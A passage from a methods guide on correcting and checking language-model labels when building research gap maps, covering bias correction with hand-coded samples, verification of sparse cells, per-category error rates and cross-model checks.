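Ludwig and colleagues study the more general problem of using a model's labels in a further analysis, such as a regression. In the December 2025 revision of their paper, they prove that uncorrected labels are safe for every possible analysis only if they match the researchers' own labels on every text. Even a highly accurate model can distort the results, because its remaining errors may be related to whatever the researchers are studying. For example, a model might miss more papers from companies than from universities because companies describe their experiments in unusual terms. A map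 could then show companies neglecting a topic they had studied, even if the model was right about 95 per cent of all papers.

In one example, Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label news headlines from 2019 as good or bad for a company, using nine prompts with each model. They then estimated how the labels related to the company's share returns. For good news and returns over ten days, the middle 90 per cent of the estimates ran from −1.6 to +1.2, so the choice of model and prompt could reverse the finding. In another example, models sorted 10,000 bills from the US Congress by topic. Depending on the model and prompt, Democratic sponsors seemed between 1.4 percentage points less likely and 0.3 points more likely than others to propose bills on government operations.

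A good score on a validation sample does not remove this danger. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested models on 37 labelling tasks and measured how often their labels led to a wrong statistical conclusion. In several tasks that risk was above 50 per cent even though F1 was above 0.93.

Ludwig and colleagues recommend hand-coding a random sample, measuring how the model's errors relate to the variables in the analysis, and subtracting the resulting bias. They prove that, as the samples grow, the corrected estimate approaches the one that hand-coding everything would give. It can also be more precise than an estimate from the hand-coded sample alone if the model's labels are accurate enough. In their simulations with 5,000 bills, 250 of them hand-coded, the 95 per cent confidence interval from GPT-5-nano's uncorrected labels contained the right answer 78 per cent of the time in the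 median analysis. Correction raised this to 93 per cent, and hand-coding 125 bills gave similar results.

The accuracy condition is a serious obstacle for sparse cells. When the aim is only to count papers, the correction amounts to subtracting the average error found in the sample. The table shows the approximate 95 per cent margins if people hand-code a random 500 of the 2,000 papers, assuming the same recall and specificity as before.

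| Papers that belong in the category | Margin using the 500 hand-coded papers alone | Margin using the model's labels, corrected with the same 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | ±61 papers | ±23 papers |
| 10 | ±11 papers | ±22 papers |

The model's labels make the estimate much more precise for a category with 400 papers, but they double the uncertainty for a cell with ten. This is because the model adds about four false papers to the cell for every real one, and the number of false papers varies between samples. A team should therefore use the correction for rows and columns with many papers, and have people read the papers in cells with few.

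### Checking sparse cells by hand

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, set out to count a much rarer category, Texas crashes in which the police had noted that someone involved was pregnant. About one in a thousand of the 5,018,079 reports fit that description. At that rate, even a specificity of 99.9 per cent would have produced about 5,000 false positives, nearly as many as the real cases. Rafe and Das call the standard correction invalid for the whole collection and used it only on reports that a word search had flagged.

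The search looked for words such as "pregnant" and "expecting" and flagged 6,840 reports. A model confirmed 5,333 of them, and people checked a sample of its decisions. The model also read 499,306 of the unflagged reports and picked out 45. People checked 42 of those and found 14 real cases, which implies the word search missed about 148 cases across the state. The model made almost no false positives among the flagged reports, but two-thirds of its checked picks among the unflagged ones were wrong because real cases were so rare there. The estimate may be somewhat low, since it leaves out cases that both the search and the model missed.

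Map-makers can divide the work in the same way, with people reading every paper in any cell that might be sparse. This removes the false positives without anyone needing to know their rate. But a sparse cell may not show a low count. At the rates in the example, a truly empty cell would show 42 papers on average and up to about 55 by chance, so the team would have to check every cell showing fewer than about 60.

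Readers who check a gap need precise written rules. *Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Retnanto, Iddawela and Tan, 2026) found that human coders often applied criteria missing from their coding manual. If readers do the same, they may remove papers that belong in the cell.

The team should then search again for papers missing from the cells that still seem empty. They should search for synonyms and related terms, rank the papers the model left out by similarity to the topic, and read the ones most likely to belong. A random check is too weak because people could read 300 of the 1,949 papers that the model left out of the example cell, find none that belong, and still miss as many as 18. The team should also repeat the search outside the original 2,000 papers, including on company websites.

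Random checks are also easy to misread. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), a model flagged posts that contained disclosures. People found that 463 of 600 flagged posts were correctly flagged, and that 6 of 361 unflagged posts (1.7 per cent) contained disclosures the model had missed. The paper calls this 1.7 per cent the false-negative rate and concludes that missed disclosures are rare. But it is the share of unflagged posts that contained disclosures. At that rate, the 34,987 unflagged posts would contain about 580 missed disclosures, and whether that is a small share of all disclosures depends on how many the model found.

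A gap map should report error rates for each category, because an average mostly reflects the common ones. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) used models to label scientific articles with the kinds of codes that experts use. Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 of about 0.86 for "new finding", but between 0.14 and 0.20 for "controversial". Rarity alone can produce much of such a difference. With the same recall and specificity, the model in the worked example would have an F1 of 0.97 for a category containing half of the papers and about 0.31 for the cell with ten papers.

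*Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) offers an efficient way to estimate these rates. A random sample shows how common a category is, and a separate check of flagged items gives the precision. Recall is then the precision times the share of items flagged, divided by the true share. But a random sample of 500 from the example map would contain only two or three of the ten papers. For the sparsest cells, the team should therefore report raw numbers, such as "9 of 51 belonged", instead of a percentage with a wide margin of error.

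Some categories may be too unreliable to publish. GPT-4o now does much of the coding for the EPPI Centre's map of research on language models in health and social care. According to the EPPI Centre's *About this map* (2026), the team dropped the classification by type of service because the model could not apply it reliably. A label on each record shows whether people or AI coded it, so users can filter out the model's work.

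Finally, the team should repeat the whole mapping with a second model and have people read the papers that the two models place differently. At the price Cinar and colleagues paid for their COVID-19 papers, a second run on 2,000 papers would cost less than $40. The team should measure the second model's error rates separately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying one model's error rates to another without a good reason.

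A gap that disappears in the second run is doubtful, but one that appears in both runs may still be false. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that two models often give the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate overall. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on extracting 22 facts from each of 91 papers on AI for brain imaging. When all four gave the same answer, it differed from the experts' in 14.2 per cent of cases, or 4.7 per cent when different wording with the same meaning counted as a match. For the most complex facts, all four agreed only 21 times, and 8 of those answers matched the experts' exactly. Deciding whether a paper studies deception or only mentions it is probably more like extracting these complex facts than copying the name of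 a journal.

Checking one cell takes a manageable amount of time. *Large language model-based paper classification framework with key-insight extraction and confidence-weighted voting* reports that people usually screen titles and abstracts at 60 to 120 records an hour. The estimates below also assume that people read the 200 most likely misses and spend 15 minutes on the full text of each doubtful paper.

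| Task for the example cell | Papers | Hours for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| Check the papers the model put in the cell | 51 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Read the likeliest misses | 200 | 1.7–3.3 |
| Read the full text of doubtful papers | 20 | 5 |
| Total | | 7–9 |

With two independent readers, that comes to 14 to 18 hours, plus time for the search outside the map. The savings shrink as the number of cells grows. Checking eight cells would mean reading about 2,000 abstracts, as many as the whole map contains. A team that wants to verify more than eight should probably screen every paper once for all the sparse cells together.
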